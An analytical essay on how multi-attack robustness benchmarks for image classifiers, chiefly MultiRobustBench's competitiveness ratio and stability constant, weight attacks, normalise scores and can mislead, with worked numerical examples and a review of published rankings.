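This section groups the JPEG attack with pixel noise because training has similar effects on both, although the images look different and Kang and colleagues call the attack "conspicuously distinct" from ℓp attacks. When Dai and colleagues added synthetic training images to a perceptually trained model, its worst-case scores improved on the ℓp, JPEG and LPIPS attacks but not on StAdv, ReColor or elastic attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a large undefended network scored 0% under the JPEG attack and 39.1% under the elastic one. A smaller network of a similar design, trained on ℓ∞ attacks, scored 39.0% under JPEG and 23.8% under elastic.

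The weights can greatly change how two models compare. Suppose model A has 80% accuracy on the five noise types and 20% on the other four, while model B has 40% and 70%. Both average 53.3% over the nine types, but if the four families count equally, A scores 35% and B scores 62.5%.

Something similar happens with real models on ImageNet-UA. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend training on ℓ2 attacks as a stronger baseline than training on ℓ∞ attacks, partly because an ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 averaged 13.9% over the eight core attacks and an ℓ∞-trained one averaged 10.0%. But the JPEG attack accounts for the entire gap. The ℓ2-trained model scored 39.7% on it and the ℓ∞-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ∞-trained model averaged slightly higher, 10.4% to 10.2%. An ℓ2-trained model also led on the CIFAR-10 version, 45.8% to 41.5%, which gives the recommendation some other support.

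The choice of strengths affects the average too. Kang and colleagues warn that testing too many strengths in one part of the range can make an attack look artificially strong or weak. They start each range at the highest strength that barely hurts a model trained on that attack. They end it where such a model falls below 25% accuracy or where the images start to confuse people. In between, they pick six strengths whose difficulty roughly matches that of their ℓ∞ attacks. Dai and colleagues use evenly spaced strengths and correct for difficulty when they calculate the score.

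No set of weights is neutral. A company worried about distorted camera images has good reason to give spatial attacks more than 22% of the weight. Visitors to the MultiRobustBench website can recalculate the scores for a subset of attacks, although this doesn't change the official ranking. The worst-case score is a minimum, so it doesn't give extra weight to near-duplicate attacks. But it depends entirely on the hardest attack included, and adding an attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

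### Whether wider coverage is getting cheaper or more reliable

A leaderboard with more attack types depends on more attack code, and the quality of that code varies a lot. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises results from AttackBench, which ranks attacks instead of defenses. AttackBench compared 102 attacks on nine networks and gave each attack the same limit on queries (forward or backward passes through the model). For each network, the best result from any attack at each strength forms a lower envelope. An attack's optimality measures how close it gets to this envelope.

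The same attack can perform very differently across software libraries. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD reached 90.9% optimality in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues say such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Someone using the weaker version would overestimate every model's robustness, probably by different amounts. AttackBench makes ℓp testing more reliable by identifying good implementations, but it doesn't cover attacks such as StAdv, elastic or ReColor.

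Testing many attack strengths now takes less computation. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image, so a single run gives a threshold for each image, and those thresholds give the accuracy at every strength. MultiRobustBench instead gets its thresholds by repeating attacks at fixed strengths. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines several minimum-norm attacks and keeps the smallest successful change that any of them finds. It builds the mixture step by step, each time giving more queries to the attack that offers the largest improvement per query.

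Scionis and colleagues chose their mixtures using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, a mixture produces a full accuracy curve for one norm, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries for a single strength. To compare the two, they ran AutoAttack at ten strengths and joined the points with straight lines.

| Norm | Models on which the mixture's curve was at least as close to the envelope | Average difference in robust accuracy at the usual strength |
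|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 0.6 points lower with the mixture |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 1.5 points lower with the mixture |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 0.2 points higher with the mixture |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so the mixtures did better for ℓ1 and ℓ2, while AutoAttack did slightly better at the usual ℓ∞ strength, the setting RobustBench uses for most of its entries.

The mixtures also allow testing to stop early. More queries can only reveal smaller successful changes, so a model's accuracy curve can only go down as testing continues. If a new defense's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the full curve of an existing one, the other 8,000 queries are unnecessary. Scionis and colleagues show this with a model trained on the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, whose ℓ∞ curve was entirely below that of a model trained on ℓ∞ alone.

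The full curves are useful because rankings change with attack strength. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defenses with AutoAttack at ten different ℓ2 strengths, 17 of the defenses moved by at least five places. Some movement is inevitable, since rankings at very low strengths mostly reflect accuracy on clean images. Under ℓ∞, they found only one pair of models, on ImageNet, that swapped places only at strengths above the usual limit.

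Rankings also change with the norm, so even the pixel-noise attacks aren't interchangeable. One ℓ∞-trained model by Gowal and colleagues came first of 20 under ℓ∞ but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. These rankings compare the area under each model's full accuracy curve.

All the attacks in the mixtures are white-box ℓp attacks that use gradients. Scionis and colleagues say that others could add black-box, patch or semantic attacks, because the method only needs a distance for each image, but they haven't tested this. The method therefore reduces the work of testing more strengths and norms, but not yet the work of adding a new spatial or colour attack.

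## The competitiveness ratio

Dai and colleagues rank defenses by the competitiveness ratio (CR), which combines the 181 accuracies that MultiRobustBench measures for each defense into a single number. The CR compares a defense's accuracy under each attack with that of a model trained specifically to resist that attack.

### Why raw accuracies are hard to compare

Accuracy under attack depends on the attack as well as the defense. A score of 25% could mean that the defense is weak, or that the attack is so strong that no known model does much better.

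Kang, Sun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against six attack types and recorded the best accuracy they could reach at six strengths of each. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the best accuracy was 91.0% at the weakest setting and 23.1% at the strongest. A defense that scores 23% at the strongest setting has done as well as specialised training, but the same score at the weakest setting would be 68 points below it. Even a defense that matched the specialised networks at all six strengths would average only 66.9%.

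ImageNet-UA currently has this problem because Kaufmann and colleagues take a plain average of accuracies over eight attacks. The best score is 27.7%, from a large network called DINOv2. That score is hard to interpret because nobody has measured how many of the remaining 72.3 points a model could gain.

One solution is to adjust the attacks until they are about equally hard. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, use 18 attacks outside the ℓp family and adjust their strengths until an ℓ∞-trained model scores between 20% and 60% on most of them. But the strengths then depend on that model's weaknesses. If it resists elastic attacks poorly, those attacks will be weakened and become easy for other models. Dai and colleagues leave the attacks unchanged and correct the scores instead.

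### The formulas

Let acc(h, P) be the accuracy of model h under attack P, and let acc\*(P) be the best accuracy that any model of the permitted kind could reach under P. The two versions of CR are:

average CR = 100 × average over P of [ acc(h, P) / acc\*(P) ]

worst-case CR = 100 × minimum over P of [ acc(h, P) / acc\*(P) ]

The average could give more weight to more common attacks, but the leaderboard's average doesn't. MultiRobustBench has a separate ranking for each version, and higher is better in both. Its website also charts the CR for each individual attack type, which Dai and colleagues call single-CR.

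CR divides accuracies, while the adversarial game described earlier divides errors. The two can give quite different impressions of the same shortfall. In this invented example, the defense is five points below the best possible accuracy under both attacks:

| Attack | Best possible accuracy | Defense's accuracy | Ratio of errors | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 90% | 10 / 5 = 2.00 | 94.7 |
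| Strong | 10% | 5% | 95 / 90 = 1.06 | 50.0 |

The shortfall looks worst on the weak attack when expressed as a ratio of errors, but on the strong attack when expressed as a ratio of accuracies. A defense could therefore win the game comfortably on a very strong attack and still get a poor CR there.

### Estimating the reference accuracy

Dai and colleagues estimate acc\*(P) as the average robust accuracy of the three small networks they train on each attack. They also train three networks without any attack, for a total of 543. All are ResNet-18s, which take little compute to train.

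Dai and colleagues train each network for 100 passes through the data and keep the version from the pass with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. Choosing and scoring the version on the same test set probably makes the reference slightly too high, which would lower every defense's CR a little.

Other choices could make the reference too low. For perceptual attacks, the reference networks train on a fast approximation of one of the two attacks used in the test. Each network also trains at exactly the strength of its test. Kang and colleagues instead take the highest accuracy that any of their adversarially trained networks reaches, and they allow the training strength to differ from the test strength because this sometimes improves accuracy. MultiRobustBench could do the same with the 60 networks it already has for each attack type.

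### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 images and three attacks, two of which are the same type at different strengths. All the numbers are invented.

| Attack | Reference accuracy | Defense's accuracy | CR for this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ℓ2 | 80% | 72% | 90 |
| Strong ℓ2 | 40% | 20% | 50 |
| Spatial | 60% | 15% | 25 |

The defense classifies 20 images correctly under the strong ℓ2 attack, and it also gets all of these right under the weak one. Suppose six of the 20 also survive the spatial attack. There are then at least seven ways to summarise the results:

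| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average CR | (90 + 50 + 25) / 3 | 55.0 |
| Worst-case CR | Lowest of 90, 50 and 25 | 25.0 |
| Plain average accuracy | (72 + 20 + 15) / 3 | 35.7% |
| Union accuracy | 6 of 100 images | 6.0% |
| mUAR (the earlier score) | Average of 100 × 92/120 and 100 × 15/60 | 50.8 |
| CR_exp (rejected) | 100 × (72 + 20 + 15) / (80 + 40 + 60) | 59.4 |
| CR_max (rejected) | 100 × 15 / 40 | 37.5 |

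The plain average looks poor partly because the strong ℓ2 attack is hard for every defense to resist, which average CR adjusts for. Worst-case CR is determined by the spatial attack, where the defense is furthest behind a specialised model.

### The two rejected variants

CR_exp averages the defense's accuracies and the reference accuracies separately, then divides the first average by the second. CR_max divides the defense's lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy. Dai and colleagues rejected both because they are harder to interpret than scores that compare each accuracy with its own reference. CR_max can even compare accuracies under two different attacks, as in the example, where it divides the defense's accuracy under the spatial attack by the reference accuracy for the strong ℓ2 attack.

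Another good reason to reject them is that neither affects the order of the models. The denominator is the same for every defense, so CR_exp gives the same ranking as plain average accuracy, and CR_max gives the same ranking as lowest accuracy.

The variants are therefore also useful for checking how much the correction for difficulty matters. Dai and colleagues found that CR_exp leaves the top three of the average ranking unchanged, so those models would also lead under plain average accuracy. CR_max gives the same top three as the worst-case ranking but in reverse order, so the correction determines which model comes first in that ranking.

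Both variants gave higher scores than the official versions. CR_max can never be below worst-case CR because its denominator is the lowest reference of all. CR_exp is higher than its official version only when a defense tends to do relatively better on the easier attacks.

### Why the minimum is not union accuracy

Worst-case CR uses one attack for the whole test set, whichever gives the lowest ratio, while union accuracy lets the attacker choose a different attack for each image. If one attack succeeds only on the first half of the images and another only on the second half, the defense has 50% accuracy under each attack but a union accuracy of zero.

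Union accuracy can't be higher than the lowest single accuracy and can be much lower. In the worked example, the lowest accuracy is 15% and the union accuracy is 6%. The three accuracies alone would allow any union accuracy from 0% to 15%, so calculating it requires results for each image.

Dai and colleagues object that union accuracy is biased by the difficulty of the attacks. If the best possible model can only guess at random under one of the attacks, no defense can have a union accuracy above the guessing rate, however well it handles the others. Dividing by the reference fixes this, because a defense that matches the best model on that attack still scores 100.

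I think both measures are useful. Worst-case CR is better for finding where a defense trails specialised training, but union accuracy more closely describes a real attacker who knows all nine attack types and could try each one on every image. MultiRobustBench already finds the lowest successful strength for each image and attack type, so it could calculate union accuracy at chosen strengths without running more attacks.

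### The earlier score, UAR

Kang and colleagues had already used reference accuracies in 2019, under the name adversarial training accuracy (ATA). Their score for one attack type, first called unforeseen attack robustness (UAR), adds up accuracies over six strengths before dividing:

UAR = 100 × (sum of the defense's accuracies) / (sum of the reference accuracies)

"Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries" includes the reference accuracies so that others can score a new model without doing adversarial training themselves. mUAR is the mean UAR across attack types, which for ImageNet-UA were ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise.

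UAR and average CR weight attack strengths differently. In the worked example, the defense has ratios of 90 and 50 under the weak and strong ℓ2 attacks. Average CR weights these equally, which gives 70. UAR weights each ratio by its reference accuracy, which is twice as high for the weak attack, and gives 76.7.

Dai and colleagues criticise mUAR for weighting all attack types equally, which they say can bias it towards types of a certain difficulty. This criticism seems mistaken, because UAR already divides by the references for its own type. A defense that reaches half of the reference everywhere therefore gets 50 on every type, hard or easy. Difficulty affects the weights only within a type.

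The 2019 results show why a score across several types is useful. Kang and colleagues trained networks on ℓ∞ attacks of increasing strength, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

| Training strength (out of 255) | Clean accuracy | UAR for ℓ∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
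| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Increasing the strength of ℓ∞ training attacks from 4 to 16 improved ℓ∞ robustness by 17 points but lowered mUAR by almost 5. Training on ℓ2 attacks gave a higher mUAR, up to 50.7. Training on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together took twice the computation and raised the best mUAR only to 50.9.

In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues adopted a plain average, called UA2, which makes new attacks much easier to add because nobody has to train reference networks for them.

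### Scores above 100

A defense can score above 100 because acc\*(P) comes from small networks with ordinary adversarial training and is lower than the best possible accuracy. The leading RobustBench entry has 73.71% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. If the ResNet-18 reference were 50%, the entry would have a CR of 147 for that attack.

A model can also beat the reference on an attack it never trained on. Under the spatial attack, the perceptually trained model by Laidlaw and colleagues scored 64.5%, while a spatially trained model scored 53.9%. If the spatially trained model were the reference, the perceptually trained one would have a CR of 120 on that attack.

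Dai and colleagues see the fixed, small reference as an advantage because CR then reflects improvements from better architectures. However, the score mixes the quality of a training method with the size of the network and the amount of data. The formula also has no cap, so a ratio above 100 on one attack can offset a low ratio on another. For example, ratios of 147 and 53 average to 100.

The quality of the reference networks can change the ranking too. If a reference is too low, every defense's ratio for that attack goes up by the same factor, and the attack counts for more in the average. Suppose two defenses face two attacks, and the reference accuracy for the first attack is 80%:

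| Defense | Accuracy under attack 1 | Accuracy under attack 2 | Average CR if the second reference is 40% | Average CR if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 75.0 | 67.5 |
| B | 70% | 24% | 73.8 | 67.8 |

Defense A leads with the first set of references. If someone retrains the second reference network and it scores ten points higher, defense B leads, although neither defense has changed.

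### Attacks with low reference accuracy

One extra point of accuracy under an attack adds 100/acc\*(P) points to the ratio for that attack. In the CIFAR-10 tables by Kang and colleagues, the reference accuracy acc\*(P) ranges from 92.2% for a weak ℓ1 attack to 17.3% for a very strong ℓ2 attack. An extra point of accuracy therefore adds 1.1 points to the ratio for the ℓ1 attack and 5.8 for the ℓ2 attack. So a small gain under a very strong attack raises average CR about five times as much as an equal gain under a weak one.

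The effect is extreme for the ℓ∞ JPEG attack on the 100-class ImageNet subset, where the reference accuracies are 85.0%, 83.2%, 79.3%, 72.8%, 34.8% and 1.1%. The last is about what random guessing would achieve. If a defense gains one point of accuracy at that strength, its average ratio over the six strengths rises by 15.2 points, but its UAR rises by only 0.3 because UAR adds up the accuracies before dividing. This is an advantage of UAR, and Kang and colleagues say they chose their normalisation to be stable.

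Low reference accuracies are probably also the least reliable, since training on very strong attacks can fail. Kang and colleagues had trouble training CIFAR-10 networks on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks stronger than the ones they report, and left those runs out. A reference network that fails to learn might score 10% by always giving the same answer. Any defense with 10% accuracy would then get a full score on that attack.

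### How one attack can decide the worst-case score

A defense with a ratio of 60 under 180 of the conditions and 2 under the remaining one would have an average CR of 59.7 and a worst-case CR of 2. A nearly useless defense with a ratio of 3 under every condition would rank above it on the worst-case leaderboard.

Dai and colleagues tracked a perceptually trained network across 200 passes through the data and found that its overall worst-case CR fell. When they calculated the worst case separately for each attack type, it generally improved with training for every type except elastic. The overall score followed the elastic attack, so it didn't reflect the improvement on the other types.

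Small differences in worst-case CR can also come from very few images. The top two models on the 2023 leaderboard scored 3.30 and 3.04. If the same attack determined both scores and its reference was at most 95%, the gap amounts to fewer than 25 of the 10,000 test images.

### A classifier that always gives the same answer

The following thought experiment and its calculations are not from Dai and colleagues. A classifier that labels every image a frog would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. No attack can change its output, so its accuracy is also 10% under every attack.

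Its ratio is lowest where the reference is highest, which is the condition with no attack. An undefended network typically has about 95% accuracy there, so the frog classifier's worst-case CR would be:

100 × 10 / 95 ≈ 10.5

This is more than three times the leading score of 3.30. It also explains why Dai and colleagues write that every existing defense does worse than random guessing in the worst case. If no reference is above 95%, a ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.1% under the deciding attack, well below the 10% from guessing. An attacker can push a model below chance by steering it away from the right answer, but this doesn't work on the frog classifier because it ignores the image.

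The leaderboard's rule against zero gradients would exclude this classifier, but Dai and colleagues saw a similar effect in ordinary networks. When they trained on ℓ∞ attacks, worst-case CR dropped quickly during the first 50 passes and then stayed about level. Their explanation is that an untrained network is essentially guessing, so it has about 10% accuracy even under the worst attack, and it becomes more vulnerable as it learns to use the image. A high worst-case CR is therefore impressive only if the model is also accurate on clean images, which the leaderboard reports in a separate column.

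The frog classifier does much worse on the average leaderboard. Its exact score depends on all 181 reference accuracies, but the 36 CIFAR-10 values from Kang and colleagues, which cover six of the nine ranked attack types, allow a rough estimate.

| Score | Frog classifier, using the 36 references |
|---|---|
| Plain average accuracy | 10.0% |
| Union accuracy | 10.0% |
| Average CR | 17.6 |
| Worst-case CR | 10.8 |
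| mUAR | 14.7 |
| CR_exp | 14.7 |
| CR_max | 57.8 |

An average CR of 17.6 is far below the 2023 leader's 67.76. The average on MultiRobustBench could be higher or lower, because the two sets of references come from different tests. Kang and colleagues used attacks that aim at one randomly chosen wrong class, which are easier to resist, but they ran some attacks at strengths far beyond the leaderboard's. The frog classifier would still be unlikely to win, since it would score only about 56 even if half of the references were 10% and the other half were 90%.

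CR_max looks worst in this test. It gives the frog classifier, which ignores its input, a score of 57.8 because the lowest reference is only 17.3%. That score would make the classifier appear more than halfway to the best possible result.

Part of the problem comes from having only ten classes. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right 1% of the time and have an mUAR of about 1.5. An undefended network scored 14.0 on that subset.

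## The stability constant

Dai and colleagues use the stability constant (SC) to measure how abruptly a defense's accuracy changes between similar attacks, such as ℓ2 changes of up to 0.50 and up to 0.51. CR doesn't show this. A lower SC is better because it means accuracy changes more gradually, which they call stability. The leaderboard shows SC beside CR but doesn't rank by it.

### How SC is calculated

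To decide which attacks are similar, Dai and colleagues use an attack-strength function, s, which gives each attack a number for its difficulty. With a single attack type, s could simply be ε. To compare different types, the leaderboard uses the error of the reference networks, which is 100% minus the reference accuracy. The formula for a model h is:

SC = max over P₁ and P₂ of |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

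P₁ is an attack in the defender's knowledge set, which the leaderboard counts in the same way as "% attacks seen". P₂ is any other attack whose difficulty is within 3 percentage points of P₁'s. SC is the steepest change in accuracy per point of difficulty. A model that loses one point of accuracy for each extra point of difficulty has an SC of 1.

In this invented example, the defender trained on ℓ2 attacks:

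| Attack | Known? | Reference error (s) | Defense's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 at 0.375 | Yes | 28% | 72% |
| ℓ2 at 0.5 | Yes | 33% | 66% |
| Weak ℓ∞ | No | 30% | 68% |
| Medium spatial | No | 34% | 16% |
| Strong spatial | No | 60% | 5% |

Three pairs fall within the window:

- ℓ2 at 0.375 and weak ℓ∞: 4 / 2 = 2
- ℓ2 at 0.5 and weak ℓ∞: 2 / 3 ≈ 0.7
- ℓ2 at 0.5 and medium spatial: 50 / 1 = 50

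The stability constant (SC) is 50 because this defense loses 50 points of accuracy between the ℓ2 attack and the medium spatial attack, although the medium spatial attack is barely harder for a model trained on it. The strong spatial attack is excluded because it is much harder than either known attack.

Two attacks can be close in difficulty but differ in every other way, so SC covers much more than the step from 0.50 to 0.51. The leaderboard doesn't test that step, since its next ℓ2 strength after 0.5 is 0.625. If the reference error rises by more than three points between 0.5 and 0.625, the window excludes that pair too.

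### Published values

These are the SCs for models trained on one attack type. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and altered images.

| Defense | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1110.00 | 2309.50 | 5823.00 |
| TRADES | 940.29 | 2164.00 | – |
| Variation regularization | 904.71 | 1801.00 | 4947.00 |
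| Data augmentation with synthetic images | 457.71 | 2056.50 | – |

Five models trained on the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks have stability constants (SC) from 1494 to 2502. The lowest of these is from a method by Madaan and colleagues that picks one of the three attacks at random for each image. A version with extra training data has a higher CR (67.76 instead of 63.54) but a higher SC (1901.25). Manifold regularization has an SC of only 1.75.

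### What variation regularization achieved

In 2022, Dai and colleagues introduced variation regularization, a penalty on varying outputs. For each training image, they search the permitted changes for the two altered versions whose outputs are furthest apart, then add that distance, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the training loss. They aimed to narrow the gap between losses under known and unforeseen attacks, and theirs is the only defense on the leaderboard built specifically for stability.

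With the penalty, SC was 18% lower for ℓ2, 22% lower for ℓ∞ and 15% lower for LPIPS than with ordinary adversarial training on the same architecture. For ℓ2, it was only slightly lower than with TRADES, and much higher than for the model trained with synthetic images, which did not use the penalty. That model also used a larger network, so the images alone may not explain its lower SC.

Other tests also show gains. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* tested the penalty on twelve attacks:

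| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over twelve attacks | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.08% | 44.25% | 0.10% |
| ℓ2 with the penalty | 89.99% | 48.94% | 5.40% |
| ℓ∞ | 85.53% | 48.66% | 1.31% |
| ℓ∞ with the penalty | 82.58% | 50.50% | 5.08% |

A penalty based on random noise takes less compute than variation regularization and raised union accuracy slightly more, to 6.23% for ℓ2 and 8.36% for ℓ∞. But unlike variation regularization, it lowered accuracy under the training attack, by more than ten points in the ℓ∞ case.

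### Why the values are so large

An SC of 5823 can't describe a decline over any meaningful range of difficulty. The model with that score has 71.58% accuracy on clean images, so its accuracy can hardly differ by more than 71.58 points between two attacks. The difference in reference error must then be at most 71.58/5823, or about 0.012 points, which is roughly one image in 10,000.

The other published values also look like ordinary accuracy gaps divided by tiny differences. This is inferred from the figures, and Dai and colleagues do not give this explanation. Accuracy on 10,000 images is a percentage with at most two decimals, so the gap between two accuracies also has at most two. The value 5823 equals 58.23 divided by 0.01. Multiplying the four ℓ2 values by 0.07 gives 32.04, 63.33, 65.82 and 77.70, apart from rounding. Only about 7% of arbitrary values would fit this way, so it is unlikely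 that all four fit by chance.

The true differences may be smaller still. Each reference error is an average over three networks, so it can change in steps of 1/300 of a point. The value 5823 also equals 19.41 divided by 1/300. All six of the ℓ2 and LPIPS gaps calculated with 0.07 and 0.01 remain exact to two decimals when divided by three, which would be an odd coincidence if the larger differences were real.

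The next table gives the smallest difference that fits every value in a group. The number of pairs includes those outside the window.

| Training attacks | Known conditions | Pairs with a known condition | Difference in reference error (points) | Implied accuracy gaps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 890 | 7/300 ≈ 0.023 | 10.68 to 25.90 |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 1,239 | 6/300 = 0.020 | 36.02 to 46.19 |
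| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 16 | 2,760 | 4/300 ≈ 0.013 | 19.92 to 33.36 |
| LPIPS | 21 | 3,570 | 1/300 ≈ 0.003 | 16.49 and 19.41 |

The difference shrinks as the number of pairs grows, as expected if near-ties between reference errors determine the result. If the errors were spread evenly over 80 points, the closest of 890 random pairs would typically be about 0.04 points apart, and the closest of 3,570 about 0.01. So the LPIPS models may have the highest SCs mainly because they have the most known conditions. Their implied accuracy gaps are smaller than those of the ℓ∞ models.

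Dai and colleagues also found that narrowing the window from 3 points to 1 changed the SC of only one defense, manifold regularization, so the deciding pair for each of the other 15 models must have reference errors within one point of each other.

### Noise in the reference models

Differences this small are well within the variation between training runs. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) gives a standard deviation of 0.182 points in robust accuracy over five adversarially trained ResNet-18s. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives 0.28 points under AutoAttack, also over five runs. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports an accuracy of 54.44 ± 0.39% for ten larger networks.

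Averaging three runs reduces the noise, but not nearly enough to measure the differences in the table above reliably. With a standard deviation of 0.182 to 0.28 points per run, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard deviation of about 0.15 to 0.23 points. This is at least six times those differences, and for LPIPS at least 45 times. Even if the ℓ2 difference is really 0.07, the noise is at least twice as large.

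Much of this noise probably comes from the limited size of the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 without attacks and found a standard deviation of 0.15 points in test accuracy. Networks that did unusually well on one half of the test images did almost no better than average on the other half. A difference of 0.01 points between two reference errors is therefore almost no evidence of which attack is harder.

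Retraining the reference networks could change SC several-fold without any change to the defenses. Suppose a defense has a gap of 19.41 points on the deciding pair:

| Difference in reference error | Ratio for this pair |
|---|---|
| 1/300 of a point | 5823 |
| 0.1 points | 194 |
| 1 point | 19.4 |

Another near-tie might then decide the score. If two attacks had exactly the same reference error, the formula would divide by zero.

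Statisticians have a similar problem when they estimate how steep a function is from data. Calliess (2017), in *Lipschitz Optimisation for Lipschitz Interpolation*, notes that the largest slope between measured points has no upper limit when the measurements are noisy. One remedy is to subtract twice the maximum noise from each difference in the function's value before dividing. Subtracting a fraction of a point from a gap of 20 points would barely change SC, because its problem is in the denominator.

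Measuring the reference errors perfectly wouldn't solve the problem either. A spatial attack and an ℓ2 attack could be equally hard for specialised models while a particular defense resists only one, which would make the slope between them infinite. Reporting the largest accuracy gap within the window without dividing it would make more sense, as would treating all differences in reference error below one point as one point.

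### Cases where SC misleads

A classifier that always gives the same answer has an SC of 0, the best possible score, because its accuracy never changes. A model can also become more stable by getting worse on easy attacks. In the 2022 tests by Dai and colleagues, variation regularization lowered an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.83% to 72.91% and raised its accuracy under the training attack slightly, from 47.47% to 48.84%. The gap between the two shrank from 35 points to 24, mostly because clean accuracy fell.

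This also complicates the finding that SC rises during training, because an untrained network is stable for the same reason. As the network learns, its accuracy improves more under some attacks than others, so SC can rise even while average CR improves.

SC also counts improvements as instability. The conference slides by Dai and colleagues describe it as measuring how much accuracy fluctuates under a slightly harder attack, but the formula ignores the direction of the change. For example, the perceptually trained model by Laidlaw and colleagues had 9.8% accuracy under one known LPIPS attack at a distance of 0.5 and 64.5% under the unforeseen spatial attack. If the two attacks had similar reference errors, the higher accuracy under the spatial attack would give the model a high SC.

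Training on more attacks can also hurt the score. Suppose two teams submit identical models, but one trained only on ℓ2 attacks and the other on all three norms. The second team's SC is a maximum over the same 890 pairs plus 1,870 more, so it is at least as high as the first team's. The extra training can still lower SC if it makes the model's accuracy more even. The best three-norm model has an SC of 1494, lower than that of any of the four ℓ∞ models.

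Manifold regularization, by contrast, has only the no-attack condition in its knowledge set. Few attacks are almost as easy as no attack, so a 1-point window contained nothing to compare and the defense's SC became 0. Dai and colleagues chose 3 points partly so that this defense, and future ones based on standard training, would have a nonzero SC. The pair that determines its SC of 1.75 must be between 1 and 3 points apart, so the SC reflects an accuracy gap of about 2 to 5 points near the no-attack condition. This doesn't show that the model is hundreds of times more stable than the others.

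### Comparing models with the same training attacks

The MultiRobustBench website advises using SC only to compare defenses with the same training threat model. These defenses share known attacks and reference errors, so noise in the denominators affects them all equally. If one pair of attacks determines every score, SC ranks the models by their accuracy gap on that pair. For the four ℓ2 models, the implied gaps are 10.68, 21.11, 21.94 and 25.90 points. This order is probably real for those two attacks, but another pair with nearly equal reference errors could produce a different one.

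Within these limits, SC can help show how a design choice affects a model. When Dai and colleagues trained their own networks, adding synthetic images lowered SC for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training but made little difference for LPIPS or three-norm training. Smaller networks generally had lower SCs, except with three-norm training, where there was no clear trend.

A high SC can also prompt a closer look at a defense, but it doesn't identify the attacks responsible. A chart on the website is more useful for this. It plots the defense's accuracy under each attack against the reference accuracy of networks trained on that attack. Two attacks with nearly the same reference accuracy but very different defense accuracies show the same problem as a high SC, without requiring division by a tiny number.

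## What the rankings show that a single-threat leaderboard does not

In 2023, Dai and colleagues published the first MultiRobustBench rankings, which covered 16 defended CIFAR-10 models. They ranked the models by average competitiveness ratio (CR) and by worst-case CR. No model was in the top three of both rankings.

| Ranking | Place | How the designers trained the model | Clean accuracy | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
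| Average | 1 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, with extra real images | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average | 2 | ℓ2 attacks, with a million synthetic images | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average | 3 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst case | 1 | Perceptual (LPIPS) attacks with variation regularization | 72.47% | 3.30 |
| Worst case | 2 | Perceptual (LPIPS) attacks | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| Worst case | 3 | Manifold regularization, no attacks | 72.14% | 2.47 |

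The three worst-case leaders took fourth, fifth and sixth place in the average ranking.

At the time, RobustBench's top defense was a method by Rebuffi and colleagues that uses synthetic training images. Their ℓ2-trained model came second in the average ranking, but their ℓ∞-trained model came seventh, behind the manifold-regularized one. An ℓ∞ leaderboard would place the ℓ∞-trained model far ahead of the manifold-regularized one. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a larger study of robustness to new attacks, measured 60.88% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks for a model by Rebuffi and colleagues with the same architecture. The manifold-regularized model scored only 36.8% in the tests by Laidlaw and colleagues. It probably does better on MultiRobustBench because it resists spatial attacks relatively well and because average CR gives credit for small amounts of accuracy under very strong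 attacks.

The ℓ2-trained model in second place was exposed during training to only 2.76% of the attacks, compared with 8.84% for the three-norm models, yet it ranked above all of them except the one with extra data. This doesn't show that ℓ2 training is better, because extra data also matters a lot. The first and third models used the same training method, and the extra images came with a gain of 4.2 points in CR, more than twice the gap between second and third place.

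### Attacks that remain hard

A model can have a good average and still do poorly on some attack types. Across the 16 models, the two spatial types, elastic and StAdv, were generally the hardest to resist. The highest average CR on elastic attacks was 38.48, from the ℓ∞-trained model in seventh place, and the highest on StAdv was 50.35, from the perceptually trained model in sixth place.

The overall leader therefore scored below 38.48 on the first of these types and below 50.35 on the second. To reach 67.76 overall, it must have averaged at least about 74 on the other seven. A buyer who cares mainly about spatial distortions would learn little from its overall rank.

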